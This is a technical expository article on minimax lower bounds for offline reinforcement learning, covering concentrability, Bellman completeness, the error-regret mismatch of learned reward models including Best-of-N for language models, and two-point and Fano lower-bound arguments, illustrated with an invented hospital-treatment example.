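# Minimax lower bounds for offline reinforcement learning without sufficient coverage

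## Learning a policy from fixed data: the setting and the assumptions

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each action earns some reward and also changes the situation for the next action. In offline reinforcement learning (older papers say "batch"), the learner must choose a way of acting using only a fixed set of past records. A family of theorems, most from 2019 or later, sets limits on what any such learner can guarantee. These limits depend on how well the records cover good ways of acting and on what the learner may assume about the problem beforehand.

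Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, trace the interest in this setting to fields such as clinical trials and online education, where people are part of the environment. Most reinforcement learning runs in simulators, where bad decisions do no harm. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient, and an algorithm that experiments on real patients can harm them before it has learned which treatments work. Hospitals do, however, keep records of past treatments and their outcomes.

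### A two-day hospital stay

Suppose every patient arrives with an acute infection and stays for two days. Each day the doctor chooses drug A, drug B or surgery. Overnight the patient starts to improve or gets worse, and at the end of the second day either leaves well or does not. The figures below are invented.

| Treatment | Share of records, each day | Chance that an acute patient improves overnight | Chance that an improving patient leaves well | Chance that a worsening patient leaves well |
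|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 70% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Drug B | 25% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Surgery | 5% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The patient's condition (acute, improving, worsening) is the state, the treatment is the action, and the overnight chances are the transition probabilities. The reward is 1 for a patient who leaves well and 0 otherwise. Because the next state depends only on the current state and action, this is a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each state. Its return, written $J(\pi)$, is the average total reward under that policy, which here is the share of patients who leave well.

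The policy "always drug B" has return 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. The best policy, $\pi^\star$, starts with drug B, then gives drug A to patients who improve and surgery to those who get worse. Its return is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The regret of "always drug B" is therefore 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12, or twelve patients in every hundred.

Nearly every theorem also uses the Q-function and the occupancy. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Drug A on the first day has an expected return of 0.55 if followed by "always drug B" and 0.70 if followed by the best policy. Many algorithms try to learn the best policy's Q-function, $Q^\star$, because taking the action with the highest $Q^\star$ in each state is optimal. The occupancy $d^\pi$ is the distribution over state-action pairs that $\pi$ visits. Averaged over the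 two days, the best policy's occupancy is 0.5 on (acute, drug B), 0.4 on (improving, drug A) and 0.1 on (worsening, surgery).

Many papers replace the fixed number of steps with an endless process and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Then $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the horizon, the number of steps that matter.

### The records and the task

The learner receives $n$ records $(s, a, r, s')$, each containing a state, the action taken there, the reward, and the next state. Each pair $(s,a)$ is an independent draw from the data distribution $\mu$, which the learner usually does not know. The learner must use these records to output a policy $\hat\pi$ whose regret $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$ is at most some small $\varepsilon$. Real hospital records come as whole patient histories, whose entries depend on one another, but theorists assume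 independence to simplify the proofs. They also often let $\mu$ be any distribution, including one that no policy in the hospital could have produced.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set this problem beside two others. A learner with a simulator can ask for a sample from any state and action it likes. An online learner picks its own actions and sees what they lead to, so it can go and look where it is unsure. The offline learner can do neither, and a record shows the outcome only of the treatment that the doctor actually gave. (In online work "regret" usually means the reward lost during learning, added up over time. Here it is only the shortfall of the final policy.)

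### Measuring coverage

How much a given set of records can support depends on whether they include the things a good policy would do. The usual measure is a ratio of two distributions, which theorists call a concentrability coefficient:

$$C^{\pi}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},\qquad C^\star=C^{\pi^\star},\qquad C_{\text{all}}=\max_{\pi}C^{\pi}.$$

Here 0/0 counts as 0, and any other number divided by 0 counts as infinite. $C^\star$ is single-policy concentrability, which *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses as the basis for its analysis. $C_{\text{all}}$ is all-policy concentrability, the older and much more demanding assumption.

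If the stay ended after the first night and the goal were improvement, there would be one state and three actions, and drug B would be best. With a single state, $C^\star$ is one over the share of records in which doctors took the best action, so $C^\star = 1/0.25 = 4$. One possible policy is to operate on every patient, and surgery makes up 5% of the records, so $C_{\text{all}} = 1/0.05 = 20$. If the hospital had never operated and had given drug A to the other 75% of patients, $C^\star$ would still be 4, but $C_{\text{all}}$ would be infinite. If the hospital had never operated and surgery had been the best treatment, $C^\star$ would be infinite as well.

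When both days are counted, each supplies half of the records. Under the doctors' recorded habits, 58% of patients improve and 42% get worse, so the share of records that show surgery on a worsening patient is 0.5 × 0.42 × 0.05 = 0.0105. The best policy spends 0.1 of its time there, a ratio of about 9.5. Its other two ratios are 4 and about 2, so this rare but necessary step sets $C^\star \approx 9.5$. For $C_{\text{all}}$, the worst case is a poor policy that gives drug B first and then operates on every patient who improves. Such operations are rare in the records, so the ratio is 0.4/0.0145, or about 28.

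Papers define the coefficient slightly differently. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) averages over the steps of a finite horizon, as above. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) compares $\mu$ with the distribution a policy induces at each single step, which would raise the 28 above to about 55. The coefficient is finite for the same problems under both definitions.

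$C^\star$ is at least 1, since both distributions sum to one and the occupancy cannot be smaller than $\mu$ everywhere. It equals 1 when $\mu$ matches the best policy's occupancy exactly, and then copying the doctors is enough. The learner generally cannot compute $C^\star$, because the best policy's occupancy depends on the transitions and on the policy the learner is trying to find.

An algorithm that ignores the uncertainty in its estimates may choose any policy that happens to look good, so a guarantee for it requires data that cover all policies, including bad ones. Pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the best guaranteed value given the uncertainty in the data, can in some settings rely on $C^\star$ alone.

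### What the learner may assume about values

A hospital chart with 40 yes-or-no entries has $2^{40}$ possible states, about a trillion. No dataset includes them all, so the learner has to generalise by choosing from a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate Q-functions, such as linear functions of the chart or neural networks with a fixed architecture. The mildest assumption about the class is realizability, which means that it contains the optimal Q-function, $Q^\star \in \mathcal F$. In supervised learning, an assumption of this kind is enough for good guarantees.

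Most guarantees for offline algorithms need more. Define the one-step backup of a function $f$ as

$$(\mathcal T f)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\big],$$

the expected immediate reward plus the value that $f$ gives to the best action in the next state (discounted problems put a $\gamma$ in front of the second term). $Q^\star$ is the function that this operation leaves unchanged. Bellman completeness requires that $\mathcal T f$ belong to $\mathcal F$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$.

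Adding functions to a class preserves realizability but can break or restore completeness. In the hospital example, $\mathcal F = \{Q^\star\}$ satisfies both assumptions. We then add a function $f$ that equals $Q^\star$ except that it values surgery on an improving patient at 1.0 instead of 0.6. Its backup $\mathcal T f$ has the correct second-day values, because the second day is the last and only the true rewards count. But its first-day values for drug A, drug B and surgery are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.80, instead of 0.70, 0.82 and 0.74. Since $\mathcal T f$ is neither $f$ nor $Q^\star$, the class is no longer complete, though it is still realizable because it contains $Q^\star$. Adding $g = \mathcal T f$ makes the class complete again, because the second-day values of $g$ are correct and so its backup is $Q^\star$.

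Chen and Jiang note that adding functions to a class never hurts realizability but can break completeness, so completeness is not monotone in the function class. This is awkward in practice because, as Jiang and Xie point out, switching from a class that fits badly to a richer one may violate completeness more. In supervised learning, the same switch would improve the best available fit or leave it unchanged.

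Completeness is needed because of how the algorithms work. Fitted Q-iteration, the textbook method, starts with some $f$ in the class and computes the target $r + \max_{a'} f(s',a')$ for each record. It then fits a new function from the class to these targets by least squares and repeats. The average of the target is $\mathcal T f$, so each round is a regression with $\mathcal T f$ as its true answer, and if the class lacks that function, the regression returns a different one. This does no harm in the two-function hospital class, because $Q^\star$ happens to be the nearer candidate. But Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which the method diverges even with infinite data, exact fitting and a one-parameter linear class that contains the correct function.

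Searching the class directly for a function that equals its own backup is difficult for a different reason: each record shows only one next state. After drug B on day one, $Q^\star$ gives the next state a value of 0.9 four times in five and 0.5 otherwise. Measured record by record, $Q^\star$ therefore has an average squared gap of 0.0256 at that point even though it is exactly right, and a wrong function with flatter values may have a smaller gap. Chen and Jiang analyse a method that estimates the part of the gap caused by this randomness and subtracts it. The estimate needs a second, helper class $\mathcal G$ that contains $\mathcal T f$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$, so the method still assumes a form of completeness. Liu and colleagues state the assumption in this two-class form.

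### Sample-efficient and minimax

With all-policy concentrability $C$ (in their step-by-step version) and completeness in hand, Chen and Jiang prove that fitted Q-iteration brings regret below a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible return, except with probability $\delta$, once the number of records reaches the order of

$$\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

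The required number of samples doubles when the coefficient doubles, quadruples when the permitted regret is halved, and grows sixteenfold when the horizon doubles. Squaring the number of candidate functions only about doubles it, so very large classes are feasible. The number of states does not appear in the bound.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) defines a method as sample-efficient if the number of samples it needs is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, the concentrability coefficient and $\log|\mathcal F|$, with no dependence on the size of the state space. The polynomial can have any degree, so a method whose sample requirement grew with the tenth power of the horizon would qualify, even though it would be impractical. A proof that no sample-efficient method exists is therefore a strong result, because it rules out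 even methods like this.

Such proofs concern the minimax regret over a family $\mathcal M$ of problems, where each problem is a decision process $M$ together with a data distribution $\mu$:

$$\inf_{\hat\pi}\ \sup_{(M,\mu)\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb E_{D}\big[J_M(\pi^\star_M)-J_M(\hat\pi(D))\big].$$

The expectation is over the random draw of the dataset $D$. The supremum gives a fixed algorithm's worst case over the problems in the family, and the infimum gives the smallest such worst case over all algorithms. A minimax lower bound is a proof that this quantity is at least a stated number.

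The algorithm is fixed first, and an adversary who knows it then chooses the problem. The lower bound therefore says that for every algorithm there is a problem in the family on which its regret is at least the stated number, and this problem may differ between algorithms. If the order were reversed, the quantity would be zero, because for any single known problem there is an algorithm that ignores the data and outputs the best policy. So a lower bound shows that the assumptions defining the family are too weak to guarantee any algorithm lower regret across the whole family, not that a particular hospital's problem is hard. The bound applies even to algorithms that have unlimited computing power and know the family in advance, so a better guarantee requires a further assumption that makes the family smaller.

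### The question Chen and Jiang asked

By 2019 the known guarantees relied on both coverage and completeness, or a condition similar to completeness, and Chen and Jiang asked whether either was necessary.

The proof that coverage is necessary lets the algorithm choose its own data distribution, because learning is trivially impossible when the data omit something important. The problems are trees in which each sequence of actions leads to its own final state. One final state gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$, and all the others do so with probability 1/2. With three treatments and ten days, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ final states. Some policy reaches each of them with certainty, but any data distribution gives at least one of them a probability of at most 1/59,049, so the concentrability coefficient is at least 59,049. Finding the best final state takes a number of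 samples that grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the function classes satisfy both realizability and completeness. Concentrability therefore depends partly on the environment, and in some environments no data distribution can keep the coefficient small.

Chen and Jiang conjectured, but did not prove, that realizability and concentrability are not enough without completeness. They explained that lower bounds usually use a huge family of hard problems, but a learner that knows the family can use it to build complete function classes, and then the positive theorem applies. They therefore restricted the learner to knowing a state only through its "value profile", the list of values that the functions in $\mathcal F$ assign to the actions there. Even with this restriction, the learner can succeed when there are few states and the data cover them evenly. It can merge all states with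 the same profile, which have the same optimal values by realizability, and then apply plain estimation to the merged problem. A hard example, if there was one, would need a great many states and a new idea. Foster and colleagues found one two years later, which proved the conjecture.

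## Why low reward-model error on the data does not bound regret

Completeness matters only when an action has later consequences. In a one-step problem there is no next state, so the backup of any function is the true reward, and a class that contains the true reward is both realizable and complete. The remaining condition is coverage, and without it the most natural way to learn from the data can still fail badly.

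A natural method is to first fit a reward model, a function $\hat r(s,a)$ that predicts the true reward $r(s,a)$, and then output the policy $\hat\pi$ that takes the action with the highest predicted reward in each state. Developers often train language models this way, with the user's prompt as the state, the whole reply as the action, and human ratings or comparisons as evidence about rewards. The usual check on a reward model is its average error on fresh data from the same source as the training data. A reward model can have low error on such data and still lead to a policy with high regret, which Fluri and colleagues named the error–regret mismatch in June 2024.

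### From reward error to regret

Let $\Delta(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)$ be the reward model's error on a state-action pair, and let $\varepsilon^2=\mathbb E_\mu[\Delta^2]$ be its mean squared error on the data distribution $\mu$. A policy $\pi$ has true return $J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[r]$, and the model predicts $\hat J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\hat r]$. The difference $\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)$ is the average of $\Delta$ over $d^\pi$, the distribution of state-action pairs that $\pi$ visits.

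The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. And by the definition of concentrability, $d^\pi(s,a)\le C^\pi\mu(s,a)$ for every pair. Together these give

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a)^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{C^\pi\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a)^2}\;=\;\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon .$$

So if $\varepsilon=0.02$ and a policy has $C^\pi=100$, the model misjudges that policy's return by at most 0.2.

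To get from here to regret, add and subtract the predicted returns of the best policy and the chosen one:

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest predicted return of all policies. The outer two are misjudgements of single policies, so the inequality above applies to each, and

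$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big(\sqrt{C^\star}+\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\big)\,\varepsilon .$$

If the problem has $H$ steps and the learner knows the transitions, the same argument works with an extra factor of $H$.

The inequality can be tightened a little by first subtracting from $\Delta$ its average over the data's actions in each state, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) do in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. This works because an error that is the same for every action in a state cannot change which action ranks highest. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same point about a model that adds a constant to every reward. If the constant is 0.3, the squared error is 0.09 and the regret is zero.

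### A rare action with the wrong reward

A large upper bound on regret does not prove that regret is large, because the bound may be loose. A problem with one state and two actions shows that regret can be large even when the reward model has low error on the data.

| Action | Data probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

The squared error is $0.999\times 0+0.001\times 1=0.001$, ninety times smaller than in the example with the added constant, but the learner picks B and has a regret of 0.9, the largest possible in this problem. The three brackets are 0, −0.1 and 1. With $C^\star=1/0.999\approx1$, $C^{\hat\pi}=1/0.001=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon\approx0.032$, the bound is about 1.03, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

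The example works because mistakes about rare actions add little to the squared error. An error of 1 in an action's learned reward adds only that action's probability in the data. Testing on held-out data is a weak safeguard for the same reason. A test set of 1,000 fresh records has a 37% chance of containing no B, in which case the measured error is exactly zero.

Measuring how often the model ranks actions correctly, instead of its squared error, does not help either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose data probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If we draw pairs of different outputs from the data distribution, the model ranks 92% of them correctly, because most pairs consist of the two common outputs. But the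 third output has the highest learned reward and the lowest true value.

### Why maximization finds the errors

The coefficient $C^\star$ in the bound depends only on the problem and the data, so it is fixed before anyone fits a model. The other coefficient, $C^{\hat\pi}$, also depends on the model's errors, because they affect which policy the maximization selects.

Suppose three actions all have a true value of zero, and the learner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decision analysis, where people also rank alternatives by imperfect estimates of value. A policy chosen without looking at the estimates would not be overestimated on average, because its errors would be as likely to be negative as positive.

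*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) splits regret the same way in multi-step problems. It calls the error under the chosen policy "spurious correlation", because the policy and the errors come from the same data. It calls the error under the best policy "intrinsic uncertainty", which no algorithm can eliminate.

This problem is worst for rare actions, because estimates based on few records vary the most. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a problem in which the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, and every other action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 records includes twenty of these worse actions once each. The chance that at least one of the twenty has a recorded reward of 1 is $1-0.75^{20}$, or 99.7%. A learner that estimates each action's reward by its average in the records then selects such an action,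 with a regret of 1/4. If each worse action has a data probability of one in 10,000, the expected squared error of these estimates is only about 0.0004. The bad estimate arises by chance, without anyone deliberately choosing a bad reward model. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset of 500 or more records there is a problem on which this method has an expected regret of almost 0.3, even though the best action makes up at least 90% of the data.

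How much damage the errors do also depends on how hard the learner optimizes. A common method for language models, Best-of-N, draws $N$ replies from a base policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. It cannot produce any reply more than $N$ times as often as the base policy does. If the data come from the base policy, then $C^{\hat\pi}\le N$ and the last bracket is at most $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$. Applied to the two-action example, the method gives these figures:

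| Draws ($N$) | Chance that B is among them | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.901 | 0.891 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.910 | 0.814 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.963 | 0.331 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Here the base policy is already close to optimal, so extra draws can only hurt. Usually they help at first, because a small sample may not contain a good reply. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the regret by the sum of a term that shrinks roughly as $1/N$ and one that grows as $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$. They also construct problems in which the regret grows at the second rate, up to logarithmic factors, even though the base policy covers good replies well.

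Experiments with language models show the same rise and fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, recount a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which a large reward model stood in for human judges. As the trained policy moved away from the base policy, its true reward rose with the square root of the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $K$) and then declined. Aouad and colleagues ask how far one should optimize with $M$ comparisons between pairs of replies. In their model, where replies have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain over the base policy is at most

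$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of replies that suit a given prompt. With $p=1$ and 300,000 comparisons, the size of their largest dataset, the limit set by the data is about $5.2\sigma$. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to about $5.6\sigma$. More data therefore justify more optimization, but only slightly more.

The regret of 0.9 in the two-action example arises when the learner maximizes the reward model completely. Training that stops early may never reach the bad action. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient, which changes a policy in small steps and gives each output an influence proportional to its current probability. They compare training on the true reward with training on a reward model that is wrong only about outputs the initial policy rarely produces. The two policies stay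 close for a limited time if the initial probability of those outputs is below a threshold. But this threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training, and the proof covers only a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients.

### When small error is enough

Low error does guarantee low regret if it is low compared with the data probability of the rarest action. Let $\mu_{\min}$ be the smallest data probability of any state-action pair. One pair contributes $\mu(s,a)\Delta(s,a)^2$ to the squared error, and this cannot exceed the total, so $|\Delta(s,a)|\le\varepsilon/\sqrt{\mu_{\min}}$ for every pair. No policy's return can then be off by more than that amount, and

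$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\mu_{\min}}}.$$

To keep regret below 0.1, we need $\varepsilon^2\le 0.0025\,\mu_{\min}$. In the two-action example, this limit is 0.0000025, which is 1/400 of the actual squared error.

The condition is easy to meet when a problem has few actions. In the hospital example with one night and three treatments, where surgery is the rarest at 5% of the records, the squared error must be at most 0.000125. If the learner uses each treatment's recorded improvement rate, the expected squared error with $n$ records is about $0.65/n$, which falls to that level at about 5,200 records.

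Huang and colleagues treat a text reply as a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$, replies of 100 tokens. Their probabilities sum to at most one, so the rarest has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$, and the squared error would have to be even smaller to give a useful bound on regret. For a class that contains the true reward, Lee and colleagues prove an error bound inversely proportional to the number of records when each comes from a separate prompt. At that rate, the learner would need more than $10^{470}$ records, far more than anyone could collect.

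All-policy concentrability is stricter than necessary. Nearly all of the replies it counts are gibberish, and a rare reply does no harm if no reward model in the class could rank it first. Lee and colleagues therefore count only replies that some reward model in the class ranks first, which gives a smaller version of the condition. This helps when the class is restrictive. With a flexible class, someone would have to show that no reward model in it gives the top score to any odd string missing from the data, and a low average error on the data is not evidence of that.

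### One procedure or every procedure

This argument applies only to the procedure of fitting a reward model and then maximizing it. Another procedure may still succeed on the same data, as one would in the two-action example. About ten of the 10,000 records would show action B, each with a reward of 0, so a learner that averaged those ten rewards would never choose B.

A learner that has only the faulty model, $\varepsilon$ and the data probabilities can still do well. The model's error on an action $a$ is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\mu(a)}$, which is about 0.03 for A and 1 for B. Subtracting these amounts from the learned rewards, which is the simplest form of pessimism, leaves a guaranteed value of about 0.87 for A and 0 for B, so the learner picks A and has no regret. Lee and colleagues prove that such a pessimistic rule has a regret bound that depends on $C^\star$ but not on $C^{\hat\pi}$.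 In the problem with many rare actions, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the regret of a similar rule shrinks towards zero as the records accumulate. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) found the same contrast for data made up of comparisons instead of ratings in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*.

Showing that every procedure fails is harder, because the proof must also cover pessimistic learners and methods nobody has thought of yet. It needs at least two problems, rather than one bad reward model, and these problems must have different best actions but produce the same data, or data too similar to tell apart.

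## Two problems that produce the same data: the simplest lower bounds

If two problems produce the same data and no policy does well in both, every learner does badly in at least one of them. Statisticians call this argument the two-point method, or Le Cam's method. It also works when the data are only similar, but the bound is then smaller.

### From similar data to regret

Let $L_1(\pi)$ and $L_2(\pi)$ be the regret of a policy $\pi$ in the two problems. The problems must disagree about which policies are good, so we require a number $\Delta>0$ with $L_1(\pi)+L_2(\pi)\ge\Delta$ for every policy. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the distributions of the whole dataset under each problem. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event:

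$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)=\sup_A |P_1(A)-P_2(A)|.$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the data always reveal which problem the learner faces.

The learner sees only the dataset $D$, so it outputs the same policy $\hat\pi(D)$ in both problems. Its expected regrets in the two problems therefore add up to

$$\sum_D\Big[P_1(D)L_1(\hat\pi(D))+P_2(D)L_2(\hat\pi(D))\Big]\;\ge\;\Delta\sum_D\min\{P_1(D),P_2(D)\}\;=\;\Delta\,(1-\mathrm{TV}).$$

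The inequality follows from replacing both probabilities with the smaller one and then using $L_1+L_2\ge\Delta$. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so every learner has expected regret at least $\frac{\Delta}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$ in one of the problems. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) states the lemma in this form for any loss function.

The total variation distance is awkward to compute for thousands of records, so most proofs bound it using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, which is the average of $\ln(P_1/P_2)$ when the data come from $P_1$. This divergence adds up over independent records, so $n$ records have $n$ times the divergence of one. Pinsker's inequality, which *Breaking the Total Variance Barrier* (2026) uses in the same way, then gives $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This bound is useless once the divergence reaches 2,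 so many proofs instead use $\mathrm{TV}\le 1-\frac12 e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, where the right-hand side is always below 1.

### An arm that nobody has tried

A problem with one state and one step is a bandit, and its actions are called arms. Suppose there are two bandits in which arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, and all $n$ records are of arm 1. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 in the first bandit and 0 in the second.

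The learner picks arm 2 with some probability $p$. If arm 2 has reward 1, the best return is 1 and the learner gets $\frac12(1-p)+p$, so its regret is $(1-p)/2$. If arm 2 has reward 0, the best return is 1/2 and the learner gets $\frac12(1-p)$, so its regret is $p/2$. These regrets add up to 1/2 for every $p$, so the larger is at least 1/4. Every dataset consists of $n$ copies of the same record, so the total variation distance between the two data distributions is zero and the bound does not depend on $n$. A learner that tosses a fair coin has a worst-case regret of exactly 1/4, while one that always picks the same arm has a regret of 1/2 in one of the problems.

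The bound holds even if the learner uses a class of two reward functions, one of which is the true one, so that the class is realizable and Bellman complete. Both functions have zero error on the data, so no training method or test that uses data from the same source can tell them apart.

A pessimistic learner sets $p=0$. Its regret is 0 if arm 2's reward is 0, and 1/2 if the reward is 1. This is consistent with the guarantees for pessimism, because they depend on $C^\star$. When arm 2's reward is 1, the best arm is missing from the data and $C^\star$ is infinite, whereas $C^\star=1$ when the reward is 0. Requiring $C^\star$ to be finite therefore excludes the problem in which the pessimistic learner fails.

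Coverage may also be missing for only some states. If a fraction $\xi$ of patients have conditions for which the records show only one of two treatments, we can repeat the argument for each condition, and the regret is at least $\xi/4$. With $\xi=3\%$ that is 0.0075, or less than one patient in a hundred. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that their upper bounds can also allow for such gaps, with an extra term for the uncovered part of the best policy's occupancy.

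### A best arm that is rare

Now suppose a fraction $1/C^\star$ of the $N$ records come from arm 2. Arm 1 gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0. Arm 2 gives reward 1 with probability $\frac12-\delta$ in the first problem and $\frac12+\delta$ in the second, and otherwise 0. Whichever arm the learner picks, it loses $\delta$ in expected reward in one of the problems, so $\Delta=\delta$. Records of arm 1 have the same distribution in both problems, so only the roughly $N/C^\star$ records of arm 2 help distinguish the problems.

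With $C^\star=100$ and $N=10{,}000$, about 100 records show arm 2, and their average reward has a standard error of about 0.05. A natural rule is to pick arm 2 if this average is above 1/2. Its results depend on the gap $\delta$:

| Gap $\delta$ | Chance of picking the wrong arm | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 46% | 0.0023 |
| 0.0375 | 23% | 0.0085 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | under 0.01% | under 0.00002 |

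The learner's expected loss is largest when the gap is slightly smaller than the standard error. A tiny gap is hard to detect, but missing it does little harm, and the learner almost never misses a large one. At $\delta=0.0375$, the total variation distance is about 0.55 and the two-point lower bound is 0.0085, which equals the learner's expected loss, so no other rule can do better in the worse of the two problems.

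For general $N$ and $C^\star$, each record of arm 2 has a divergence of about $8\delta^2$, and Pinsker's inequality gives $\mathrm{TV}\le 2\delta\sqrt{N/C^\star}$. The regret is then at least $\frac{\delta}{2}\big(1-2\delta\sqrt{N/C^\star}\big)$. The adversary's best choice is $\delta=\frac14\sqrt{C^\star/N}$, which makes the bound

$$\frac1{16}\sqrt{\frac{C^\star}{N}}.$$

In the example, $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$ is 0.1 but the bound is 0.006, so the constant matters for calculating an actual number. The rate is more useful for comparisons. It shows, for instance, that halving the regret takes four times as many records. Since only $N/C^\star$ matters, these 10,000 records are no more useful than 200 records split evenly between the arms.

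### The bounds of Rashidinejad and colleagues

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove lower bounds of this kind for three settings. The table omits constant factors, and $S$ is the number of states. Each bound stops growing when it reaches the largest possible regret. A contextual bandit is a one-step problem with several states, such as choosing one treatment for each patient when there are several kinds of patient.

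| Setting | Coverage | Lower bound on worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | $C^\star\ge2$ | $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$ |
| Bandit | $1<C^\star<2$ | $\exp\!\big(-(2-C^\star)\ln\frac{2}{C^\star-1}\,N\big)$ |
| Contextual bandit, $S\ge2$ | $C^\star\ge1$ | $\sqrt{S(C^\star-1)/N}+S/N$ |
| Markov decision process, $\gamma\ge\frac12$ | $C^\star\ge1$ | $\sqrt{\dfrac{S(C^\star-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3N}}+\dfrac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2N}$ |

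**The change at $C^\star=2$.** The rare-arm example requires $C^\star\ge2$. It uses the same data distribution for both problems, so the coverage condition must hold whichever arm is best. When arm 1 is best, its share of the data, $1-1/C^\star$, must be at least $1/C^\star$.

When $C^\star$ is below 2, the best arm makes up more than half of the records on average, and a learner that knows this can ignore the rewards and pick the most common arm. If $C^\star=1.25$, doctors gave the best treatment to at least 80% of patients on average, and the chance that it appears in half or fewer of 100 records is below one in a billion. To build a lower bound here, the adversary has to change the data distribution along with the rewards, so that the better arm is also the more common one in each problem. Counting the arms then distinguishes the two problems, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially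 in $N$. When $C^\star$ is above 2, the best arm may be in the minority, and picking the most common arm can fail however many records there are.

**Why the number of states matters.** In a contextual bandit, suppose all $S$ states are equally common and each has its own doubtful action, which may be slightly better or slightly worse than the familiar one. The learner can't use records from one state to learn about another. Each state has $N/S$ records, of which a share $1/C^\star$ show the doubtful action, so the rate becomes $\sqrt{SC^\star/N}$. With 25 states and the earlier numbers, each state has about four useful records and the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5. For $C^\star\ge2$, replacing $C^\star$ with $C^\star-1$ does not change the order of the bound.

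Proving this takes more than two problems, because the learner has to be wrong in many states at once. Rashidinejad and colleagues choose at least $e^{S/8}$ problems, any two of which have different best actions in at least a quarter of the states. They then apply Fano's inequality, which bounds how well anyone can identify one problem among many. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) puts these tools in one framework. In that framework, the two-point method is the simplest case of comparing mixtures of problems, which also yields Assouad's method, another standard way to handle many decisions at once.

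**The term with $C^\star-1$.** When $C^\star$ is close to 1, the records come from near-experts, and the data can be misleading in only a few states. The best actions make up at least $1/C^\star$ of all records, so worse actions make up at most $1-1/C^\star$. The states in which worse actions are at least as common as the best one therefore account for at most $C^\star-1$ of the best policy's visits, or 10% if $C^\star=1.1$.

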